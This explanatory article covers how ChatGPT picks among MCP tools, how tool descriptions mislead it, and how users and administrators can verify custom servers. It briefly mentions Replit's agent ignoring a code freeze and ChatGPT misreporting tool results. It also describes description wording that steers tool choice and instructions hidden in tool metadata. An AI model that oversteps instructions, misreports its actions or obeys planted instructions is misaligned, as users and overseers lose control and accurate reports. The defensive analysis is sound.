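A model's price and prestige are poor guides to how well it chooses tools. GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and Google's cheaper Flash model did slightly better than its Pro model. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, called a decoy in about three in ten runs. OpenAI has released newer models since, so that rate may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

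The last column matters because a model that calls a correct tool after a wrong one can often still finish the task. Among runs with a decoy call, 52% succeeded when the model went on to call a correct tool, compared with 16% when it didn't. That is reassuring for a lookup, where the bad result can be ignored, but a correct second call can't undo an email that the first call sent to the wrong list.

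The experimenters deliberately put tempting alternatives in front of the models, so these rates are not the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong. Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable. For example, a tool that only returns forecasts for Mumbai is a sensible choice when the user wants a forecast for Mumbai. The six larger models chose decoys that claimed extra power in 21.6% of the tasks where those decoys appeared, compared with 9.4% or less for decoys with any other flaw. But a person might also pick the tool that claims to be more accurate, and would be right to if the claim were true.

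### Whether a longer list causes more mistakes

Babu and Iyer gave four models 102 calendar, email and file tasks and a library of 100 invented tools. They compared six ways of choosing which tools the model sees at each step. Their own method shows the model only the tool it needs next.

The method treats a task as a set of known facts, s. Each tool requires a set of facts, R, and produces a set, E. A tool can run when s includes all of R, and afterwards the known facts are s ∪ E. The software looks for the shortest series of tools that adds the goal to the known facts and shows the model the first tool in that series.

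In the dentist example, the known facts are the date, a description of the event and the new time. The goal is an updated event. `update_event` can't run yet because the identifier is missing, but `search_events` can run and will supply it, so the model receives only `search_events`. Once it has the identifier, it receives only `update_event`. It never receives `create_event`, because creating a new event doesn't help update the existing one.

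| Tools the model sees | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| The 10 best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Every tool that could run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every tool on the route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next tool on the route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The keyword results show that a shorter tool list is not always better. A search for words like "appointment" and "dentist" can leave out the one tool the task needs, and then every call the model makes is wrong. The full list of 100 tools at least included the right one.

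The 99% in the last row reflects the software more than the models, because a model that sees only one tool can't pick the wrong one. The researchers also gave the software the goal of each task and an accurate list of what every tool requires and produces, which a real assistant lacks. MCP tool definitions don't include such a list of effects. If an assistant had to work out the goal from the user's words and wrongly decided that the user wanted a new appointment, it would offer the model only `create_event`, and even a good model couldn't do what the user asked.

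The averages hide large differences between models. With all 100 tools, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks and made 2.62 wrong calls per task, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also completed every task, but made 1.10 wrong calls per task. Babu and Iyer count any call as wrong if it isn't the expected next step, so some of these may have been harmless, such as reading an event before changing it. Still, a benchmark that reports only completed tasks can miss mistakes that would matter with a live mailbox.

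*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model classified documents by topic less accurately when it received 100 of them instead of 10. The documents came from 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions. Accuracy fell from 66% to 50% when one search program supplied the documents, and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so the smaller drop amounts to five answers. The result fits the idea that irrelevant text distracts a model, but the test did not involve choosing tools.

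What Repantis and colleagues offer on tools is a calculation. Suppose a user has N tools, of which R would suit the task, and a filter shows the model K of them. If the filter picked at random, the chance that it would include at least one suitable tool is:

**P = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)**

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K tools from N. Repantis and colleagues give an example with 58 tools, four of them suitable. A random filter includes a suitable tool 31% of the time if it shows 5 tools, 83% if it shows 20, and 100% if it shows all 58. Even a perfect filter can't beat 100%, so they conclude that a filter that shows every tool can't do better than chance.

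That is correct for the filter, but it doesn't show much about the model. A list of every tool always contains the right one, but the model still has to find it, and it can choose well or badly. Picking one of the 58 at random would be right only 7% of the time. The paper leaves testing its prediction on agents to future work.

Similar tools may be a bigger problem than long lists. When Anand and Chattaraj added all six kinds of decoy to every task, five of the six larger models sent a smaller share of their calls to decoys. GPT-5.2's share fell from 17.8% to 11.8%. The researchers suggest that the extra competition made these models read the descriptions more closely. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 29.1% to 71.5% because it got stuck calling decoys. For a capable model, then, a single attractive near-duplicate can do more harm than several obvious ones. Babu and Iyer's library can't show whether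 similarity or length matters more, because its 100 tools included near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids` as well as unrelated tools.

### The case that good models already choose well

Most of this may be out of date for leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 called a decoy in 11 of 360 runs, and two of the four models in Babu and Iyer's test completed every task with 100 tools in view. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and concluded that leading models are consistently good at choosing the tool for simple requests that need a single call, and have improved steadily.

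Some of the older findings no longer seem to apply to these models. The clearest case is invented tool names, which were common enough in Llama 3.1 8B to justify renaming every tool but were rare in the leading models of 2025. A result from an 8-billion-parameter model still matters to someone who runs one on a laptop, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

The optimistic view is less convincing for longer conversations. In the review by Albayaydh and colleagues, models did considerably worse when they had to keep track of earlier steps or decide whether to call a tool at all. Small error rates also add up. If each call independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a task with 20 calls has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong call. That number of calls is realistic, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 20 rounds of tool use per task in the test by Li and colleagues.

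Even a model with a good average can fail some users. It may choose correctly among well-made tools but do worse when two connectors offer nearly the same thing. Many people have such a pair, for instance a work calendar and a private one.

### When a follow-up goes to the wrong connector

Suppose both calendars are connected and both offer `create_event` and `update_event`. ChatGPT puts the meeting with Alice and Bob in the work calendar, and the server returns the identifier `evt_4821`. The user then types "make it 45 minutes". That message doesn't specify a calendar or an event, so the model has to work out both from the conversation.

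If the model sends `evt_4821` to the private calendar, the server should return an error, because that calendar has no such event. If the model then tries the work calendar, the user may never notice the mistake. The result is worse if the model searches the private calendar first. It might find a dinner with Alice and Bob and extend that, or find nothing and create a second meeting. In either case, the server would report success and the original meeting would still last 30 minutes.

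In November 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that a follow-up call went through a different connector from the one that had started the task. A single report can't establish why this happens or how often.

An @ mention applies to only one message. This could make such a switch more likely, because a user who mentions the work calendar once may assume that ChatGPT will keep using it.

A switch can also change whether a confirmation prompt appears. If the user has strict settings for the work calendar but "Always allow" for the private one, a follow-up that goes to the private calendar by mistake could run without the prompt the user expects.

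### What the user can do

OpenAI's developer guide recommends that users name the tool they want, rule out the alternatives and state the order of the calls. For the 45-minute meeting, a careful follow-up could look like this:

```text
Use update_event in Work Calendar to change evt_4821 to 45 minutes.
Do not use Private Calendar or any other app.
First read the event and check that Alice and Bob are invited.
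Then update it.
```

The first line specifies which of two similar tools to use, and the identifier specifies which event. The second line keeps the model from switching to another app if the call fails. The last two lines help prevent a premature change and give the model a chance to notice that it has the wrong event before changing anything.

Few people will write four lines of instructions to add 15 minutes to a meeting, and opening the calendar may be quicker. For everyday requests, naming the right app again in each follow-up takes one word and removes the most likely confusion. The longer instructions are worth the effort before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a message to customers.

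The model may fail to follow any of these instructions, just as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze. The guide's other remedy, enabling fewer connectors, doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the private calendar isn't available in the conversation, the model can't call it. Turning off individual tools can also help, as the early user with the very large server found.

The user still has to choose carefully which tools to turn off, or they will hide tools their tasks need, as the keyword filter did. Moving an appointment takes two tools, `search_events` and `update_event`. Someone who only ever reschedules can leave those on and turn off `create_event` and `delete_event`, so the model can't create a second appointment instead of moving the existing one.

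## How tool descriptions mislead the model

Turning off unneeded tools leaves the model fewer to confuse, but it still has to choose among the rest by their definitions. If a tool's description is vague, incomplete or too similar to another tool's, even a capable model can make a tool call the user didn't want.

### Documentation and instruction

The calendar tool `create_event` had a two-sentence description. The first sentence, "Create an event and email an invitation to each attendee," documents what the tool does. The second, "Use this for meetings, not for personal reminders," guides the model on when to choose it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the first role to a software specification and the second to a prompt.

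When a description is vague, a programmer can read the code or try the tool on test data, but the model can't see the code, and its first attempt may already change something. An accurate description can also be too general to help the model choose a tool. For example, "Updates a record" might be true of ten tools in the same list.

### Four faults and their errors

The following tools belong to an invented server for a customer helpdesk:

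| Fault | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing purpose | `run_macro_7`, "Runs macro 7", refunds a customer's postage | Asked to refund postage, the model replies that it can't |
| Overlap with another tool | `add_note` and `add_comment` are both "Adds text to a ticket", but customers can read comments | The model posts a private remark where the customer can read it |
| Unstated side effect | `close_ticket`, "Closes a ticket", also emails the customer a survey | The ticket closes, and the customer gets an email that nobody asked for |
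| Unclear inputs | `set_priority` takes a `level` from 1 to 5, with no explanation that 1 is the most urgent | Asked to make a ticket urgent, the model sends 5 |

A confirmation prompt would help little with any of these problems. With the missed refund, there is no call to confirm, and the survey doesn't appear in the inputs of `close_ticket`. A user who sees `level: 5` may also assume that 5 means urgent.

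Unclear input definitions can also lead the model to invent a value. Suppose `assign_ticket` requires an `agent_id`, and the user asks ChatGPT to give a ticket to Priya. If the tool definition doesn't explain where agent IDs come from, the model may write `"priya"` or `"agent_12"`. Either value passes the schema check, and `"agent_12"` could belong to one of Priya's colleagues.

OpenAI tells developers not to rely on the model to guess identifiers, which account to use or any other value that a correct call needs. In this case, the developer could add a tool that looks up staff by name and mention that tool in the description of `agent_id`.

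A model may also avoid an unclear input. Hasan and colleagues describe a server for Yahoo Finance whose price-history tool description mentioned "start" and "end" but didn't give the inputs' exact names or the date format. In their scenario, users ask about a few weeks of prices, and the model instead uses a broader `period` input that fetches several years. Another version of the server names `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format, so the model can request only the dates it needs.

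### How common the faults are

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 counted as a fault.

| Fault | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| No limits stated | 89.8% |
| No guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Inputs poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
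| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

Almost all the tools (97.1%) had at least one fault in their descriptions. Requiring a description to have no faults is demanding, since a simple tool may not need examples or a list of limits. But only 10.4% had both a clear purpose and adequate guidance on use, the two things a model most needs to choose the right tool.

Even tools from well-known companies could have poor descriptions. PayPal's `create_invoice` had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", which leaves unclear whether the customer receives anything. The 23 servers maintained by companies or other official bodies did not score significantly better than the 80 community servers, though a comparison this small could miss a modest difference.

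The scoring models read only the definitions, so they couldn't tell whether the descriptions were true. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assessed accuracy as part of a larger study of 10,831 servers, and found wrong explanations of inputs in 3,449 of them (about 32%) and missing descriptions of the returned result in 3,093. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because the model has no reason to ask the user about an input that appears clear.

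### When wording alone decides

Faults like these leave the model with too little information, but a description can also sway the model's choice without adding information. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models two tools that did exactly the same thing.

When the two descriptions were also identical, the order of the list mattered most. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran each of their 258 test requests in both orders, then changed one description to see how the choice shifted:

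| Change to one description | Use of the changed tool compared with the original: GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Added a claim that the tool is the most effective and "should be called whenever possible" | 7.5 times | 7.8 times |
| Added a claim that the tool is "actively maintained" | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Added "Developed by Google" | 1.4 times | No real change |
| Rewrote it at greater length | 1.3 times | No real change |
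| Added a usage example | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |

Combining several changes raised the ratio above 11 for both models. In a wider test of ten models, tools with a boastful sentence in their descriptions had a correct-use rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for the originals.

The tools in the experiment were identical, so choosing the one with the boastful description did no harm. The results don't show that a model would choose such a tool over one that plainly fits the request better. They matter most when two descriptions give the model little other basis for choosing.

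*Plugins*, OpenAI's guidelines for its public directory, bans this kind of steering. Descriptions may not try to get the model to pick one plugin over another or encourage it to call a tool for anything beyond the tool's purpose, and tool names may not include words such as `best` or `official`. Custom servers don't go through the directory's review.

### Two tools that update a customer

Suppose a shop's customer database has two tools for changing records. `update_customer` changes one field and leaves the others alone. `save_customer` replaces the whole record, so any field missing from the call becomes blank. The developer has given both the same description:

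```json
[
  {
    "name": "update_customer",
    "description": "Update a customer.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
        "field": { "type": "string" },
        "value": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["customer_id", "field", "value"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "save_customer",
    "description": "Update a customer.",
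    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
        "name": { "type": "string" },
        "email": { "type": "string" },
        "phone": { "type": "string" },
        "address": { "type": "string" },
        "contact_preference": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["customer_id"]
    }
  }
]
```

An employee asks ChatGPT to change Dana Reid's email address. `save_customer` has an input named `email`, while `update_customer` has only an unexplained `field` and `value`. The model could easily settle on the first of these and make this call:

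```json
{
  "name": "save_customer",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "C-20417",
    "email": "dana.reid@example.com"
  }
}
```

The customer number and the new address are both correct, so an employee who reads the confirmation prompt will probably approve it. The server reports success, but most of Dana's record is gone:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Dana Reid | Blank |
| Email | dana@example.org | dana.reid@example.com |
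| Phone | 555-0142 | Blank |
| Address | 3 Station Road | Blank |
| Contact preference | No marketing | Blank |

If the shop's mailing program treats a blank preference as consent, Dana will also start receiving advertisements she had refused.

Making every field required would stop this call, but a model that hasn't looked up Dana's phone number might make one up to fill the field. The database would then contain a false number instead of a blank.

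### Rewriting the definitions

OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* recommends starting a description with "Use this when…" and adding the cases in which the model should not use the tool. It also recommends explaining each input and listing the allowed values where only a few are valid. Applied to the shop's tools, that advice could produce these definitions, shown here without annotations:

```json
[
  {
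    "name": "update_customer_field",
    "description": "Use this when the user wants to change one detail of an existing customer, such as an email address. Other fields stay the same. Do not use it to create a customer.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "customer_id": {
          "type": "string",
          "description": "ID returned by find_customer, for example C-20417. Do not guess it."
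        },
        "field": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["name", "email", "phone", "address", "contact_preference"],
          "description": "The field to change"
        },
        "value": {
          "type": "string",
          "description": "New value from the user. For contact_preference: all, orders_only or none."
        }
      },
      "required": ["customer_id", "field", "value"]
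    }
  },
  {
    "name": "replace_customer_record",
    "description": "Use this when the user asks to replace a customer's entire record. It overwrites every field and cannot be undone. Do not use it to change single details.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "customer_id": {
          "type": "string",
          "description": "ID returned by find_customer. Do not guess it."
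        },
        "name": { "type": "string", "description": "Full name" },
        "email": { "type": "string", "description": "Email address" },
        "phone": { "type": "string", "description": "Phone number with area code" },
        "address": { "type": "string", "description": "Full postal address" },
        "contact_preference": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["all", "orders_only", "none"],
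          "description": "Which messages the customer accepts"
        }
      },
      "required": ["customer_id", "name", "email", "phone", "address", "contact_preference"]
    }
  }
]
```

The new names already distinguish the two tools. The `enum` lists prevent the model from writing "no ads" where the database expects `none`, if the assistant or the server enforces the schema. In `update_customer_field`, the allowed preferences appear only in the description, so the server has to check them.

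Guidance on the order of calls can go in the server's `instructions` field, which OpenAI also recommends for shared limits on how often the model may call the tools:

```text
Before changing a customer, call find_customer and use the ID it returns.
If several customers match, ask the user which one.
For single details, use update_customer_field.
Before replace_customer_record, call get_customer and keep every value
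the user has not asked to change.
If a required value is missing, ask the user. Do not make one up.
```

The text is short enough to fit within the field's first 512 characters.

OpenAI also recommends testing the definitions with three kinds of request:

| Kind | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: names the product | "In the customer database, change Dana Reid's email to dana.reid@example.com" | `find_customer`, then `update_customer_field` |
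| Indirect: gives only the goal | "Dana Reid has moved to 8 Mill Lane" | The same two tools, with the new address |
| Negative: belongs elsewhere | "Draft a welcome email to Dana Reid" | No change to her record |

The developer should change one part of a definition at a time and rerun the requests to see which change helped. OpenAI advises getting the negative requests right before trying to make the tool run more often. That order suits write actions because a user can repeat a request that the model missed, but may not be able to undo an unwanted change.

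### Automatic rewriting

A company with hundreds of tools may not want to rewrite each definition by hand. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini expand the descriptions of 202 tools, using records of real calls to add examples and limits. They then tested four models on 231 tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed, old text | Tasks completed, new text | Average steps, old text | Average steps, new text |
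|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps rose by 67.46%. Results also varied by subject. Of 24 combinations of model and subject area, 13 improved and four got worse.

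The table makes the increase in steps look more certain than it is. For the first three models, the researchers took the "old text" results from an earlier study. They ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next, which completed more tasks in fewer steps with the new text. Its rewrite was also shorter, without examples or explanations of inputs, so the extra text may have caused some of the other models' extra steps.

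Longer tool descriptions didn't always help. GPT-4.1 completed 67.5% of finance tasks with only the purpose and usage guidance, but 57.5% with the full rewrite. The rewriting model had added a confusing passage about a contradiction in the stock-price tool's limits. On navigation tasks, the full version was better, at 31% against 20%. In these tests, no combination of parts worked best on all types of task.

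These mixed results are a good reason to test each rewrite before adopting it. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*, describe a method from Amazon that does so:

1. Collect user requests for which the correct tool calls are known, and set some aside for a final test.
2. Run the model on the remaining requests and record its failures.
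3. If the search that shortlists tools missed the right one, have a second model, the editor, rewrite the text used for that search.
4. Run the requests again, and keep the rewrite only if the score improves.
5. Do the same with the tool descriptions, using cases in which the model had the right tool available but chose another.
6. Do the same with the input definitions, using cases in which the model chose the right tool but filled it in wrongly.
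7. Repeat the cycle. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

The edits can be small. A tool named `get_product` was originally described as returning information "for a specific product ID", and the editor changed this to "a single product ID per call". One of the failed requests had asked about two products at once.

The researchers tested the method on the 100 most common tools in a public dataset, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 making the calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor:

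| Stage | Original text | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds the right tools | 79.0% | 98.3% |
| Model chooses the right tools | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Model fills in the inputs correctly | 57.5% | 74.0% |
| All three | 32.5% | 61.0% |

The last row is the product of the three above it, so moderate improvements at each stage nearly doubled the final score. An older rewriting method, DRAFT, reached 56.3%, which suggests that most of the gain came from rewriting the descriptions at all rather than from this particular procedure. The tests covered only single requests, not longer conversations, and newer models may start from a higher score.

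An automatic rewrite can also document features that a tool doesn't have, and the method's test scores may not reveal the error. One tool, `ip_geolocation`, had no listed inputs, so the editor inferred some from users' requests and added a `batch_mode` switch for looking up several addresses at once. The test compared the model's calls with expected answers but didn't check whether a server's code supported such a switch. Developers should therefore compare an automatic rewrite with the code before publishing it.

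### What better descriptions can't settle

Better descriptions help, but even with the expanded text, GPT-4.1 failed about seven in ten of the tasks set by Hasan and colleagues. Many of those failures may have had other causes, which rewriting the descriptions wouldn't fix.

Two good descriptions can still conflict. Suppose the shop also connects a mailing-list service with a tool named `update_contact`, which its developer describes with "Use this when the user wants to change a customer's contact details." The description is clear and true, and it follows OpenAI's advice. But the request "change Dana's email" now fits both `update_contact` and `update_customer_field`. The right choice depends on which system the shop treats as its main record, which neither developer can know.

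Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* raises the concern that tools and agents from different developers may hinder one another when used together. A server's instructions can explain how its own tools work together, but its developer can't foresee which other servers a user will connect. OpenAI advises developers to repeat their test requests after adding tools, but a developer may not know when a user adds someone else's server.

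The person who connects both services is better placed to resolve the conflict. OpenAI suggests stating a preference at the start of a conversation, such as using the company database for authoritative data and other sources only if the database returns nothing. An administrator could also turn off `update_contact`.

When Wang and colleagues put servers with equivalent functions side by side, the one whose description met their standard was selected 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. That advantage was over badly described rivals, so much of it would presumably disappear if every developer made the same improvements.

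Longer definitions also leave less room in the context for the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tools' results, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 399 pieces of feedback on MCP. Users complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens (words or parts of words), with MCP instructions taking up 40%. A sentence that helps with one tool may therefore take up too much room if a user has connected 200 tools.

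A clear description sometimes has little effect. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a tool described with words like "use this tool to book a trip" worked when the user named the app but rarely ran when the user only asked to book a trip. The same tool passed in a separate testing program, so ChatGPT may have handled the definition differently.

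The shop's developer can protect Dana's record even if the model misreads a tool description. The server could reject a replacement that leaves existing fields blank. If employees never need to replace a whole record, the developer could remove that tool. OpenAI similarly advises developers to look for tools that serve no planned use, and not to copy an internal system's operations without considering how people will ask for them.

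## What has and has not been checked when a tool is unverified

A clear tool description is useful only if the server does what the description says. OpenAI tells workspace administrators that it has not verified custom apps, and that they should add one only if they know and trust the application behind it. Verifying a tool means answering four separate questions:

1. Who runs the server?
2. Does each tool do what its definition says?
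3. Has anything changed since someone approved it?
4. Is the result it reports true?

Who checks a tool depends on the kind of connection. A listed app comes from OpenAI's directory, an administrator publishes a workspace's custom server to colleagues, and an individual can connect a custom server for their own use.

| Question | Listed app | Workspace's custom server | One person's custom server |
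|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the server? | OpenAI verifies the publisher's identity | An administrator has to find out | The user has to find out |
| Does the tool match its definition? | OpenAI tests it before listing it | The organisation, if it runs tests | The user, if they run tests |
| Has the definition changed? | OpenAI scans for changes | An administrator, after a refresh | The user, after a refresh |
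| Has the server's code changed? | Nobody except the developer | The organisation if it runs the server, otherwise nobody | The user if they run the server, otherwise nobody |
| Is the reported result true? | The user, by looking in the service | The user, by looking in the service | The user, by looking in the service |

OpenAI's review makes the most difference in the first three rows. It does little for the last two, so a listed app can still change its behaviour or report a false result.

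### What OpenAI checks in a listed app

OpenAI requires developers to verify their identity under the personal or company name that will appear in the directory, and it rejects plugins from those who haven't. Users therefore know whom to hold responsible, which they may not with a custom server, but a verified publisher can still be careless or dishonest.

The developer also supplies test requests with the responses they should produce. If the server requires a sign-in, the reviewers must be able to use a demo account. Common reasons for rejection include inaccurate labels, wrong test results, and replies containing personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. OpenAI also tells developers to remove data the user doesn't need, such as internal account numbers.

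These checks test the server from outside. The code stays on the developer's machines, and OpenAI keeps only the tool definitions. For example, a shop's `find_customer` tool might work for the 20 customers in a demo account but return the wrong person when two customers share a name. The tool would still pass if no test request used a shared name. The developer writes the test requests and may overlook this case or deliberately leave it out. OpenAI says it may carry out automated scans or manual reviews, but that doesn't guarantee that a person will try other requests.

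### What can change after approval

OpenAI's later scans compare a listed server's tools with the published definitions. When a scan finds that the developer has deleted a tool, ChatGPT stops offering it. New and changed definitions must first pass automated checks.

Every call goes to the developer's live server. OpenAI warns developers that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. A change that affects only the code or the results needs no new review if it still matches the published definition.

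For example, a listed payment app might offer `refund_customer`, with an input named `amount_usd`. Its developer moves to a new payment service that counts in cents and forgets to convert the amounts:

| | On the day of the review | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Refund a customer, amount in US dollars | The same |
| Call from the model | `amount_usd: 40` | The same |
| Money the customer receives | $40.00 | $0.40 |
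| Server's reply | "Refund issued" | The same |

A scan that compares definitions would find nothing, and a confirmation prompt would look the same as before.

OpenAI requires developers to submit a new plugin if they want to move a listed server to another hostname, so an existing plugin can't start sending calls to a different one. But the server at the original hostname can still pass on the data it receives.

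OpenAI can investigate and remove a listed plugin if users report it as harmful. Its June whitepaper also describes a "kill switch" that immediately disables an interactive app, including a custom one, and says OpenAI can notify the affected administrators. Both measures depend on someone noticing the problem first, and with the refund error that would probably be a customer who expected $40.

### What an organisation has to check

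According to the whitepaper, OpenAI "does not vet or certify" custom apps. OpenAI does block known malicious domains, screen the prompts involved, check actions that can write, and monitor tool calls. These general protections may stop a suspicious call, but they don't establish that a tool works as described.

OpenAI makes the organisation responsible for vetting every custom app it deploys, whoever built it. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes custom apps as intended for developer use only, but the publishing process lets ordinary employees use them to update customer records. An employee who finds a custom app in the workspace's list of approved apps has little reason to suspect that it is meant for developers.

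How much an organisation can check depends on who wrote the server and who runs it:

- **Its own developers:** the organisation can read the code and require a second person to approve each change before it goes live.
- **An outside company:** the organisation can test the server from outside, as OpenAI does with listed apps, and ask the company what it does with the data.
- **An open-source project:** the organisation can read the published code and run its own copy, which then changes only when the organisation updates it.

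The Gnosis Research Center, a university research group, warns that an MCP server on a person's own machine runs with that person's permissions, so a malicious one could read files or steal passwords. Secure MCP Tunnel doesn't remove this risk, because it carries requests to a private server without checking what the server's code does.

OpenAI recommends testing with a pilot group whose members have different rights in the connected service. At the shop, a support clerk and a manager could both ask for a customer's payment history. If only managers should see it but the clerk gets it too, the server isn't applying the clerk's own permissions. The shop should test write actions on invented customers in a copy of the database, because a failed test on live records would damage real customer data.

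### The frozen snapshot

Because a workspace works from a frozen snapshot of a custom server's tool list, later changes by the server's developer don't apply until an administrator reviews and publishes them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, OpenAI shows changes to existing tools as a diff, a comparison that marks what the developer has removed and added. For an invented refund tool, it might contain these lines:

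```diff
  "name": "refund_customer",
- "description": "Refund one order."
+ "description": "Refund one order and close the customer's account."
```

The administrator can see that the tool now has the serious side effect of closing accounts. Leaving the update unpublished wouldn't prevent this, because calls still reach the server's new code, and the model would keep using a description that is no longer true. To prevent the side effect, the administrator has to switch off the tool.

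Months may pass before anyone looks at the diff, because OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when an app needs review. If the server no longer accepts calls based on the old definition, users may get errors, but the error message doesn't prompt them to tell an administrator. Compatible changes, such as a new optional input, may cause no error. The mistake with cents wouldn't cause an error or appear in the diff.

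The snapshot is more useful against changes to the text that the model reads. The technology site TechTarget warns that attackers can hide instructions in a tool's metadata, where a model may treat them as legitimate commands. The snapshot gives an administrator a chance to read any new instructions in a server's tool descriptions before the model does. The server can still put instructions in its results, which ChatGPT doesn't freeze.

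Someone who connects a server for personal use can also refresh the tool list, but OpenAI's developer guide doesn't mention a diff showing what changed. They could save the list with MCP Inspector and compare it with a later copy.

### When the reported result is false

In *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT*, an early user describes connecting ChatGPT to a server from Atlassian, which makes Jira, and asking for a summary of a Jira issue. ChatGPT called the correct tool and the tool returned data, but the summary was about something completely different.

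Another user in the thread had a server that returned files. ChatGPT behaved as though it had saved a file on its own system, but then couldn't open it. The user couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had failed to save the file or had invented the location.

Two reports from a beta don't show how often such errors happen, and later models may make fewer of them. They do show that a successful tool call can still lead to a false answer. The error can arise in the model, in the server or in the connection between them:

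| What goes wrong | What ChatGPT tells the user | What the tool's output contains | What the payment service contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreports the result | "The refund went through" | "Refund refused" | No refund |
| The server reports success too early | "The refund went through" | "Refund issued" | A pending refund, which the bank later refuses |
| The connection breaks after the refund | "The refund failed" | An error, or nothing | A completed refund |

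A user who expands the call in developer mode and reads the tool's output would see the first error but not the second. In the third case, the output could mislead the user into trying again and refunding the customer twice.

A third user in the forum thread found that ChatGPT disconnected partway through calls and reported an error. The user fixed this by having the server return plain text instead of structured data. Such an error only wastes time during a lookup, but during a write the user needs to know whether the change reached the service before the connection broke.

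OpenAI warns that neither an approval nor a chat message proves a financial transaction went through. The same caution makes sense for other write actions, because ChatGPT normally gets the outcome from the server's reply.

Read actions need similar caution. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can find a file's name without retrieving its contents. So a user who asks for a summary of a contract should check that the tool's output includes the contract's text, not just the file's name.

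ChatGPT's settings can also be out of date. For Microsoft apps, an "Approved" label means that a permission was part of the last successful approval through ChatGPT. A Microsoft administrator may have withdrawn the permission since then, so OpenAI tells administrators to check the current grant in Microsoft's system.

### Checking the effect in the service

The most reliable check is to look at the record without going through ChatGPT or the server. Suppose the shop employee has asked for a $40 refund to Dana Reid:

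1. Open the payment service in a browser from its usual address, and sign in there.
2. Find the refund under Dana's name or order number.
3. Compare the customer, the amount and the status with the original request. "Pending" means that the refund could still fail.
4. Look for unwanted effects, such as a second refund, a closed account or an unexpected email.
5. If the refund is missing, find out whether it is still being processed before asking ChatGPT to try again.

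Asking ChatGPT to look up the refund is a weaker check. A second lookup may correct a mistake the model made in its first answer, but if the server reported a refund that never happened, it may repeat the error.

All this makes sense for payments, deletions, messages to customers and anything else where a mistake would be serious, but nobody will do it for every status field in a task list.

After a bulk change, the user can check a random sample, but a small sample easily misses rare errors. If ChatGPT updated 200 customer records and got ten wrong, checking 20 at random would give a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one record were wrong, the chance would be 10%. If the service can export its records, comparing the full list before and after the change is safer.

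Organisations can also use logs to investigate. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, its Compliance Logs Platform records each request sent to an app and the app's response. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so organisations that need them for longer have to download them.

The logs can help show whether the model or the server made a mistake. If the server returned the right Jira issue and ChatGPT described another, the mistake was the model's. But the log of a refund contains only what the server reported, so the organisation still has to compare it with the payment service's records.

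### Malicious servers and prompt injection

A server whose owner wants to steal data can work normally during testing. OpenAI warns in its guide to using MCP servers through its API that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything in the model's context.

Starting a new conversation before using an unfamiliar server keeps earlier messages out of the context. The context may still include private information, because OpenAI says ChatGPT can also use saved memories when it works with an app. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an illness, for example, may want to turn Memory off first.

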